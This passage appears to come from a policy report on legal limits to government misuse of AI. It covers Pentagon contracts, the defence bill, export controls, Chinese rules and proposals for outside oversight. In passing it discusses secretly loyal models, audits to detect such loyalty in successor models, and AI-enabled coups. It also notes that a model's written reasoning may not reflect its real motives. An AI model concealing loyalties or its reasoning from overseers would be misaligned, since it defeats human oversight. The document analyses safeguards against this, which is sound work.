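| Human judgement over autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive | The Pentagon, or the president by ordering it to |
| Tenets for responsible AI | Pentagon memo | The Pentagon |
| Ban on improper mass monitoring at DHS | Department directive | The department; its chief AI officer can waive the ban |
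| Purchases of personal data from brokers | No general statutory ban | Congress would have to create one |

### Limits that depend on a contract

When public rules don't settle how an agency may use AI, its contract with the supplier may have to. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that such terms bind only the parties who signed them and are set without public debate.

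OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon illustrates Tillipman's concern. A few days after announcing the deal, and after a public backlash, the company published a new term under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The term begins "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving the Pentagon to decide what those laws mean. She also worries that "intentionally" may exclude information about Americans collected as a by-product of another task. OpenAI said separately that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement.

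If the Pentagon broke the term anyway, a supplier under an ordinary federal contract would usually have to keep working and seek a remedy later, normally money. Tillipman notes that the Pentagon has reportedly used a more flexible contract, an "other transaction" agreement, which has a dispute procedure only if the parties negotiated one. A supplier could withdraw, but by then the surveillance would already have happened.

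OpenAI says it can enforce its limits itself, because its models run only in the cloud, where it monitors use and can update its filters. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection on paper, since it could stop a misuse as it occurs. But if a filter blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, it isn't clear whether the filter or the "all lawful uses" clause would prevail. Hegseth's department would probably favor the clause, since he asked in a January memo for models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications.

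The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, has proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies. Its draft would bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". If the government adopted it, a supplier could not reserve the right to stop an immigration or tax agency from using its system to examine the president's critics, unless that use was unlawful. The public's protection would then depend on the statutes, which still have a gap for purchased data.

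### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could replace some of the executive's rules with its own through the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Its AI provisions are mostly administrative, such as a new programme to track faults and security weaknesses in the Pentagon's AI systems. The House committee's draft also included a framework for deploying models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

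The Senate committee's draft has more limits. It would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, and create a database of failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the draft calls for department-wide use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and allows a new military command for autonomous systems.

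O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit the human-responsibility rule to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat. The Arms Control Association says the text largely follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes substantial parts of one that Kelly had written with a House colleague. The rule was meant to prevent a president from abolishing the requirement by memorandum. Kelly still voted against the defence bill in committee. He cited its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran, and said Congress could not write the administration "another blank check".

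The draft would leave the executive some discretion. It sets specific requirements for operator control, but it also repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires the Pentagon to follow its own policy. It would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions but not from choosing nuclear targets, a use Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit.

None of this had become law by the beginning of December 2026. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill because of its cost and Trump's military action against Iran. The vote to begin debate was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Lau and colleagues report that in late November lawmakers were still trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the final text, with support from House leaders of both parties. It was therefore unclear whether the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons would survive. If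 Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the new Congress will have to start again.

Even if the weapons rules survived, they would not touch the DHS waiver or the ICE contract, because immigration agencies are outside the Pentagon.

### Laws on frontier developers

U.S. state laws on frontier AI, the most capable models, apply to the companies that build them. According to Tam, in *United States*, California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law that also requires independent audits. In theory, these laws could indirectly restrain government misuse by making developers look for it, if it is among the harms the laws cover.

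California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover the gradual jailing of critics or lawful federal activity. New York's act, as legislators first passed it in 2025, left out political repression and covered only harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come about through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

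The evidence on Illinois's SB 315 is less direct. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law in June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who think the draft's rules on frontier models draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft counts a risk as catastrophic if a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful autonomous action could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If Illinois uses a similar definition, its audits would not cover political repression either.

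A threshold based on deaths and financial damage suits engineered viruses and attacks on power grids, and it lets inspectors measure the harm, but it is a poor fit for a seizure of power. Nobody died in Yoon's attempt, and if it had succeeded, it might have ended South Korean democracy without causing close to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

One provision of the federal draft comes closer to this subject: it would require a study of censorship and "jawboning" (informal pressure by officials on private companies), with recommendations for legislation. The study could help Congress decide how to protect developers that refuse the government's demands, but it would not itself protect them.

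A later proposal from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer also concentrates on the companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces an outline, published on 19 November, that would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, punish violations with civil penalties, and give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The announcement describes no limits on how agencies use AI. The government could use the emergency power to stop a company whose leaders were misusing a model, but the power would also give the executive another way to pressure developers. Congress would therefore need to define the danger narrowly and let a court review each order quickly.

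### China, where the regulator may be the misuser

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and the main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also supervises online censorship. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability, as well as content that almost any country would restrict, such as child pornography.

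A technical standard from February 2024 sets tests for these duties. Developers should keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords to block and a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from that bank. It must also answer most of a second set of questions, on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state.

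Under the Chinese measures, the monitoring that developers use to prevent misuse can help the state act against its critics. In the cases that OpenAI published, monitoring exposed people who seemed to be working for Chinese security agencies. The measures require a provider that finds a user engaged in illegal activity to restrict or cut off the service, keep records and report to the authorities. If the law treats criticism as subversion, the provider has to report the critic. A company that refused would lose its permission to operate, and it has no independent court to appeal to.

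These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore don't cover a police bureau that runs a model on its own computers to sort citizens' posts. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 does cover state bodies, and requires them to handle personal data only within their legal powers. But they needn't tell people about this handling if doing so would obstruct their duties, and when a state body breaks the law, its superior or another government department orders it to correct the violation.

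A Chinese developer may therefore face stricter rules on what its model writes than an American one, while the Chinese government faces hardly any outside check on its own use of AI. Better-written laws alone would not change that, because the Communist Party controls the legislature, the police and the courts. A DHS waiver is a smaller problem partly because American courts can still hear a challenge to what the agency does under it, if someone learns enough to bring one.

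## Can regulation move fast enough?

Most legal limits on AI in Europe and the United States took years to write, while developers release new models every few months. Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the law that governs it. If legislators take several years to ban a form of AI surveillance, the police may already depend on it when the ban takes effect, or may have replaced it with something the ban doesn't cover.

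### Too early and too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology and it is hard to change. His example was the car. An early British royal commission thought its worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to reverse if they prove wrong, rather than trying to predict better.

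Companies may also entrench a technology on purpose. A 2025 opinion article from the think tank ISIS Malaysia accuses technology companies of releasing products before regulation catches up, to gain leverage in talks about the rules. Its example is the use of copyrighted work to train generative AI. Asking millions of owners for permission would have taken years, so developers went ahead and negotiated later from a stronger position.

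Collingridge's dilemma applies differently to repression. The harm is easier to foresee, because secret police forces kept files on millions of people long before AI, and legislators can already tell what such a force would do with software that reads everyone's messages. But waiting is more dangerous. The makers of an entrenched product can lobby against a law, but a leader who already uses AI to watch legislators, journalists and judges may be able to prevent one altogether.

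### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act is a good test of how long legislation takes, because the European Commission proposed it early, in April 2021, and much of it still doesn't apply.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring begin to apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
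| Duties begin for high-risk uses, including many by police | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The two dates for high-risk AI result from a postponement. The duties on police and other high-risk users were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025. EU legislators approved the delay before the original deadline, so they took less than nine months to postpone duties that had taken years to agree. Until the duties apply, police who run recorded footage of a march through facial-recognition software don't have to meet the Act's conditions for that practice, although EU data-protection law already applies to them.

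One advantage of the EU AI Act's slow passage was that legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to the draft. The 2021 proposal contained no such rules, and legislators were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the EU had passed the Act in a year, it would have had to amend it almost at once.

### Sixty-four times or eleven times

METR, an American organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which used a stricter 80 per cent success rate, and Anthropic both put the recent doubling time at about four months.

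If a bill takes 24 months to become law and the trend continues, the growth in that time is:

growth factor = 2^(24 ÷ months per doubling)

If models can do one-hour tasks when a legislator introduces a bill, and the length of the tasks they can do doubles every seven months, they will be able to do tasks of about 11 hours when the bill passes two years later. If the length doubles every four months, they will be able to do 64-hour tasks. Over the 45 months between the AI Act's proposal and its first bans, the seven-month rate multiplies task length by about 90.

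These figures extrapolate a trend that may not last, and nobody can currently check its upper end, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. But even the lower factor is large enough that a law listing what models can and can't do would become outdated.

It doesn't follow that governments become 11 or 64 times better at repression. METR's tasks are mostly in software, while much of surveillance consists of very short tasks repeated millions of times, such as summarising a post, which takes a person less than a minute. For a police ministry, the important factors are the cost of each summary, its access to the posts and the number of officers it can send to make arrests. The Chinese police systems that Beraja and colleagues studied were in use before 2020 and already weakened the link between favourable weather and protest.

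A police state may also need less reliable AI than a company does. A bank can't use software that misjudges half its customers, but a government that wants to frighten people may accept many wrongful arrests. AI may have been good enough for that purpose for years, which would make slow legislation a more immediate problem than forecasts of future models suggest.

Task length matters more for the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because software that replaces a general staff or a ministry has to plan and carry out work that lasts weeks. Somebody must also install the software and give it access to weapons and records, and governments buy slowly. A Pentagon agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic, and ICE awarded a contract in 2026 for a monitoring system that the Department of Homeland Security had worked on since at least 2020. Legislators therefore have more time than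 the growth in task length implies, unless officials speed up purchasing, as Hegseth is trying to do at the Pentagon.

### Three days to issue a rule

Governments can act much faster through export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department restrict sales to foreign companies without a new vote in Congress. The Act also lets the department change its list of restricted buyers without first asking for public comments, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

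The clearest use of this power against repression came in 2019. On 7 October the department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, and the listing took effect two days later. They included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, and police bodies in Xinjiang. The department cited the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell to the listed organisations. The listing limited what the firms could buy, but Chinese police could still buy from them.

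The rule on rented computing power took effect almost as quickly. The bureau filed it on 16 November 2026 and it came into force on 19 November, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chip suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch estimates that this amount is the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

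The rule addresses a gap that had been open for three years. In October 2023 the bureau barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't make clear whether this covered a Chinese company that only rented time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and Chinese companies rented computing power there that they could not buy at home.

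Most of the delay therefore came from deciding to act, not from the procedure. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

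Acting quickly also left the rule open to legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. It now says its 2023 rule already covered them, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. If a data-centre operator sues and a court agrees with the bureau's earlier advice, the court could strike down part of the rule.

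The rule would do little to stop a police bureau from sorting citizens' posts. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters of chips that could train advanced models. Running an existing model over a city's posts probably takes far fewer than 750 chips, and the bureau could use an open-weight model on computers it already owns.

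### Megaspeed's 17 months

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company at the centre of the smuggling allegations, shows that a government can have a fast regulatory tool and still be slow to use it. According to a timeline the Department of Justice (2026) published with the Commerce Department on 17 November, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time.

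Commerce didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Investigators can have good reason to delay a public listing, which warns the suspect, but that reason is weaker here because agents had already visited the site and questioned the person in charge. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce, saying it "had the pen". President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as being careful not to upset China.

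Nvidia's decision was quick, but it came a month after the government asked for its records, so it isn't evidence that the company would have acted alone. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the departments' statement announced no charges against it. Officials have also given different accounts of Alice Huang. According to CNN reporting in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not determined whether she was a spy.

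The listing may also have a loophole. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that it lacks a footnote that normally extends such bans to goods made abroad with American technology, and he questioned whether it could block sales of AI chips to Megaspeed at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected this, saying that existing rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made.

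### Controls that the executive lifted

A president can withdraw an export control about as fast as he can impose it. Companies on the Entity List could often keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries, so on 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to include those subsidiaries. It suspended the rule on 10 November, less than six weeks later. The United States did this in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Subsidiaries of the surveillance firms listed in 2019 were among those that benefited, so a control connected with the persecution of Uyghurs became part of a trade deal.

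The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was even shorter-lived. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controls on some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it, which it did 18 months later.

The same power extends to individual licences, as Nvidia's H200 sales show. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse H200 exports to China and began reviewing them case by case. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and the department approved about a quarter of them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent, which are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese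 military companies.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports the department's defence that the January rule added significant national-security requirements. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very small. But the plan gave the US government a 25 per cent fee on the sales, so the government stood to earn money from each export whose danger it was supposed to judge.

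The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish the numbers on 19 November 2026, six months after the last approvals in the records. Without his decision, voters could not have known how the department was using its discretion.

Collingridge would have approved of controls that are easy to reverse, since they let officials correct a mistake. But lifting a ban on chip exports is harder to reverse than imposing one, because the department can restore the ban a week later but can't recover the chips exported in between.

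### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress can make a control harder to lift by putting it in a statute, and three export bills are close to becoming law as part of the annual defence package. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee leader whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed on 3 December to include them. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Another would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the third would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Both chambers still have to pass the package.

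The companies had time to resist the legislation. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million. This year the makers of chip-manufacturing equipment won a smaller concession. They will need permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being completely banned from doing so. The political climate has changed mainly because of the Nvidia scandal.

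As Eastland describes it, the AI Overwatch Act would not stop sales of the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so the ban would change little unless he or a successor abandoned that view. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the bill as introduced would also give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and let it block them by joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, which weakens that power, but Congress would still learn of a sale before it happened, whereas Mast's disclosure came months afterwards.

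Legislation can take much longer than rulemaking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. If Congress passes it as part of the defence package in December, that will be about 11 months after the committee vote. The rented-computing rule took effect three days after it was filed.

### Laws about acts and laws about models

Laws may keep pace with AI better if they forbid acts instead of describing technologies. The EU had to write the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in the middle of negotiations. Under those rules, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that will become outdated, though the Commission can revise it. The bans on social scoring and on live facial recognition by police were already in the 2021 proposal. Legislators changed their scope,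 but ChatGPT gave them no reason to start again.

The 1986 US statute on communications data restricts only certain types of company, so it doesn't cover today's data brokers. If Congress instead required a warrant whenever the government obtains a long record of someone's movements, the rule would apply whether the record came from a phone company, a broker or a kind of business that doesn't exist yet, and whether an officer or an AI model analysed it.

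Even a well-drafted ban on an act needs courts to apply it to new technology, and courts can be slow. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line from outside a house was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because the agents had not entered the house. The Court didn't abandon that view until 1967, so for 39 years the amendment did not protect callers from such wiretaps, even though its text didn't need to change.

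Bans on acts also do little to uncover a secretly loyal model. Plotting a coup is already a crime almost everywhere, but it is hard to find the loyalty before anyone uses it, and inspectors will have to update their methods as models change. A statute can require inspections and leave the methods to a body that can revise them every few months.

Many of the laws that authoritarian misuse of AI would break already exist. Yoon's opponents removed him without an AI statute. WhatsApp won its lawsuit over NSO's 2019 spyware attacks partly under an American computer-hacking law from 1986. The gaps are specific, such as purchased data and national-security exemptions, and legislators can close them without predicting what the next model will do.

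ISIS Malaysia answers the claim that governments are too slow and unsophisticated by pointing out that they regulate medicine, aerospace and nuclear technology without halting progress. The comparison is useful because companies in those industries generally have to prove a product safe before selling it, a point the article only touches on. A slow regulator therefore delays the product without leaving the public unprotected. Few AI laws require such proof. Requiring approval before release would help against a dangerous model, but much less against a ministry that misuses a model that passed its safety tests.

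### Companies change their rules faster still

A developer can tighten its terms in days. Anthropic needed only an announcement to extend its ban on Chinese-owned customers, and OpenAI added a surveillance clause to its Pentagon agreement within days of a public backlash. Companies have dropped commitments just as quickly, including Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance and Anthropic's promise to pause development.

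Nvidia changed its position on chip tracking while Congress was considering a bill on it. An industry group that includes the company had said that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas companies that rent out its chips to install software that can report where the chips are. The timing suggests a pending law can change a company's behaviour before anyone votes on it. But Nvidia could relax the requirement if Congress lost interest, which is a good argument for passing the bill anyway.

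### The Congress that begins in January

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. That is a broad mandate to act on AI, but people who oppose a data centre near their home aren't necessarily worried about government surveillance.

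Control of congressional committees will affect investigations first and most, because chairs can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Senate Democrats want to know why Trump intervened to restore Huang to his job. The disclosures of late 2026 show how much one chair can make public, and a Republican made the most detailed ones.

Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to go forward, and Democrats have 56. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. They could find enough Republican votes for chip controls, which have support in both parties. They are less likely to find them for limits on the president's use of AI, and Trump would have a strong reason to veto such a bill. Their best chance is to attach the limits to a defence package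 he wants to sign.

Statutes also work only if the executive follows them. War on the Rocks notes that Congress passed a long-debated bill on Russian sanctions in September 2026 and that Trump has already issued a waiver in Moscow's favour. A surveillance law should therefore leave out waivers or require a judge's approval to use one.

Democrats haven't agreed on how to organise work on AI bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Senators have proposed both a Senate committee and a joint one with the House, and Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said which he prefers. A new committee could coordinate bills that now pass through several others, but its members could also spend the first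 months arguing over its powers.

The FRONTIER Act, by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, is the most developed bill on frontier models. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Without his support, the bill would have a harder time reaching 60 votes in the Senate. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The audits could help detect a loyalty that passes from one model to the next, if the auditors look for it.

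### State laws

States have often been quicker than Congress. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later, which took effect after three months. New York was slower. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law will apply from January 2027. The November elections gave Democrats 30 governorships, six more than before, and full control of the government in six more states. Many of the winning candidates promised to deal with digital surveillance, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

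The existing state laws on frontier models, as far as their definitions are known, target mass casualties and financial damage, so quickly passing more of them would not address political repression. States and cities have had more success restricting their own police. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. In 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its police from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, a year after a similar federal bill died in the Senate. Other states could copy Montana's law in a single session, but it doesn't bind ICE or the Pentagon, because a state can't tell a federal agency how to conduct its investigations.

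## How could the duties be divided so that neither side judges itself?

Neither a state nor a developer can oversee a federal agency alone. Oversight involves four jobs: setting limits, detecting breaches, stopping them and punishing them. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the executive does most of these jobs for itself, as the Pentagon would have done with Claude if Anthropic had agreed to that clause. Developers also judge themselves, since they usually test their unreleased models, interpret the results and decide how to use them.

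Both sides can still have a role when the duties are divided. A ministry knows its own work and can help write sensible limits, and a developer can stop misuse on its own computers sooner than a judge could. But at least one outsider has to be able to see a breach and act on it, and the suspect must not be able to dismiss that outsider or withhold the evidence.

### Approval by Congress, one system at a time

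The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), wants Congress to approve AI systems before the executive branch uses them in the functions most open to abuse. His candidates for these functions, which he calls "Protected Use Cases", are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic troop deployments. Congress would list them and then forbid AI in all of them unless a statute authorised a particular system. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly permits it.

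An agency could build and test a system without asking Congress. Before using it, the agency would send Congress a file describing the models, the safeguards and the test results. The file would list who may operate the system, for which purposes, and what changes the agency may make later. Members would negotiate over the file and vote on an ordinary bill, which the president could sign or veto. Congress could make the approval expire after a set time, or end if the agency broke a condition. The agency would need a new vote to adapt the system to a riskier purpose, but not to make a security fix.

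O'Keefe also wants a research office that works only for Congress, has separate staff for the majority and the minority, and is cleared to examine secret systems. Officials who wilfully used an unapproved system, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe prefers approving individual systems to relying on general rules because nobody can write a rule for every case. He has long argued for law-following AI, but he points out that such a system can still exploit gaps in the law, for example by buying personal data that the government would otherwise need a warrant to get. He also expects a few AI systems eventually to do the work of whole departments, and thinks their design will then matter at least as much as the choice of the person in charge, whom the Senate has to confirm.

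At present, an agency can usually go ahead if Congress is deadlocked, but under O'Keefe's proposal the ban would stay in place. He accepts that a polarised Congress might block useful systems, but replies that early Congresses decided even the number of troops and their daily rations, and that automating the executive without more oversight would be disastrous. Deadlock would also make the ban itself harder to enact, because Congress would have to pass it first, probably over a veto.

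One of O'Keefe's exemptions seems too broad. He would approve some kinds of system in advance, and he suggests including "narrow" AI because it is unlikely to replace civil servants on a dangerous scale. But the Chinese police systems that Beraja and colleagues studied were narrow, and they still weakened protest. An exemption that excluded systems for identifying or tracking people would be safer.

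Punishment would still depend on the executive, since federal prosecutors work under the president. O'Keefe models his penalties on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not granted, and no prosecution under that act is publicly known. A later administration could bring charges, unless the outgoing president had pardoned the officials. The penalty for vendors may be more useful, because a company could cite the statute as a legal reason to refuse.

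### Logs for an outside reader

Forethought focuses on detecting breaches. It wants agencies to log all their use of AI and to treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would automatically flag suspicious activity to an outside body, ideally a congressional committee or something like the court that approves foreign-intelligence wiretaps. Forethought thinks AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can scan. This is an advantage, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acted.

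Logging would solve part of the problem that zero data retention creates, because the log could stay on government computers and an overseer, rather than the developer, could read it. Logging would also continue if the agency changed suppliers. But an agency could turn off the logging or do its sensitive work with another tool. The overseer would therefore need to receive its own copy of the log as the agency worked, and notice if the records stopped arriving.

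Forethought doesn't specify what the overseer could do after receiving a flag. A congressional committee can summon witnesses and publish what it learns, but it can't order an agency to switch off a system. A court could, if Congress gave it that power.

Forethought also wants rules for how models behave when they serve a government. Developers already write documents, often called specifications or constitutions, that describe how a model should act. A specification for government use might include a rule against helping to overthrow the civilian government. Forethought wants broad public support for a small set of such rules, which would require publishing them. Outsiders could then debate the wording and test whether a model complies, but an independent party would also have to check that the version on a classified network follows the published rules.

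For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests limiting how much force one person can command and requiring several people to authorise an attack. If such weapons had been used in Seoul, these rules would have preserved some of the effect of Colonel Kim's refusals, as long as the president couldn't choose everyone whose approval he needed.

### Several suppliers, and protection for those who refuse

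A government that buys models from several companies can't lose a capability if one of them objects. It also limits the damage from a secretly loyal model, and can use one supplier's system to check the logs of another's. This is a good safeguard against a company that seeks power. But it makes a company's refusal a weaker check on the government, since a ministry is more likely to find a seller when more companies decide separately.

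The law could at least protect a supplier from punishment for refusing. Congress could amend section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit applied to Anthropic, so that openly stated contract terms don't count as manipulating a product. It could also require notice before a designation except in a real emergency. The Pentagon could still buy elsewhere. The law would protect every supplier with strong convictions, including one whose leaders object to asylum or civil rights work. It couldn't stop officials from quietly passing over a company for the next contract.

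Individual employees also need protection. Forethought wants to reform the whistleblower rules for national-security agencies so that staff can take their concerns to Congress. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of a federal law included whistleblower protections for AI developers' staff, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, dropped them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical LessWrong post, points out that the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so an employee could do the same but would have no protection against being fired for it. The omission matters most when the company's own leaders are misusing AI.

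### Meta's Oversight Board as a model

In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board proposes a body independent of both companies and governments. Meta created the Board to review the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The Board now has 21 members from all continents, and Meta must follow its rulings on individual cases. In a recent case, the Board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned about scams, and the company reversed its decision. The Board's broader recommendations don't bind Meta, but a committee tracks and publishes how the company responds to them.

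The Board's weak point is its dependence on Meta. The company chose many of the first members, including the article's author, although the Board now recruits its own members. Meta is also the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board. The author says this has not compromised the Board's independence. The rulings against Meta are better evidence of independence than a member's assurance, but each concerned a single decision with little at stake for the company. When Meta cut back its content moderation as a whole, the author could only protest.

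The article proposes a stronger version for AI, with binding decisions, members the companies don't select, and a duty to look for risks before harm occurs. Companies could pay into an industry-wide fund, so that no single company could threaten the budget. The article compares this to the Universal Service Funds, which helped expand internet access.

Such a body could order a developer to cut off a ministry, much as Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit, but it could not order the ministry to stop. It would also have difficulty finding cases, because nobody tells a protester that a model put her on a police list, whereas people usually notice when a platform deletes their post. The body would therefore need access to the developer's records, and even then the agency using the model would hold some of the most important evidence. A developer could also refuse to join unless the body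 had legal backing.

| Arrangement | Writes the limit | Sees a breach | Stops it | Punishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
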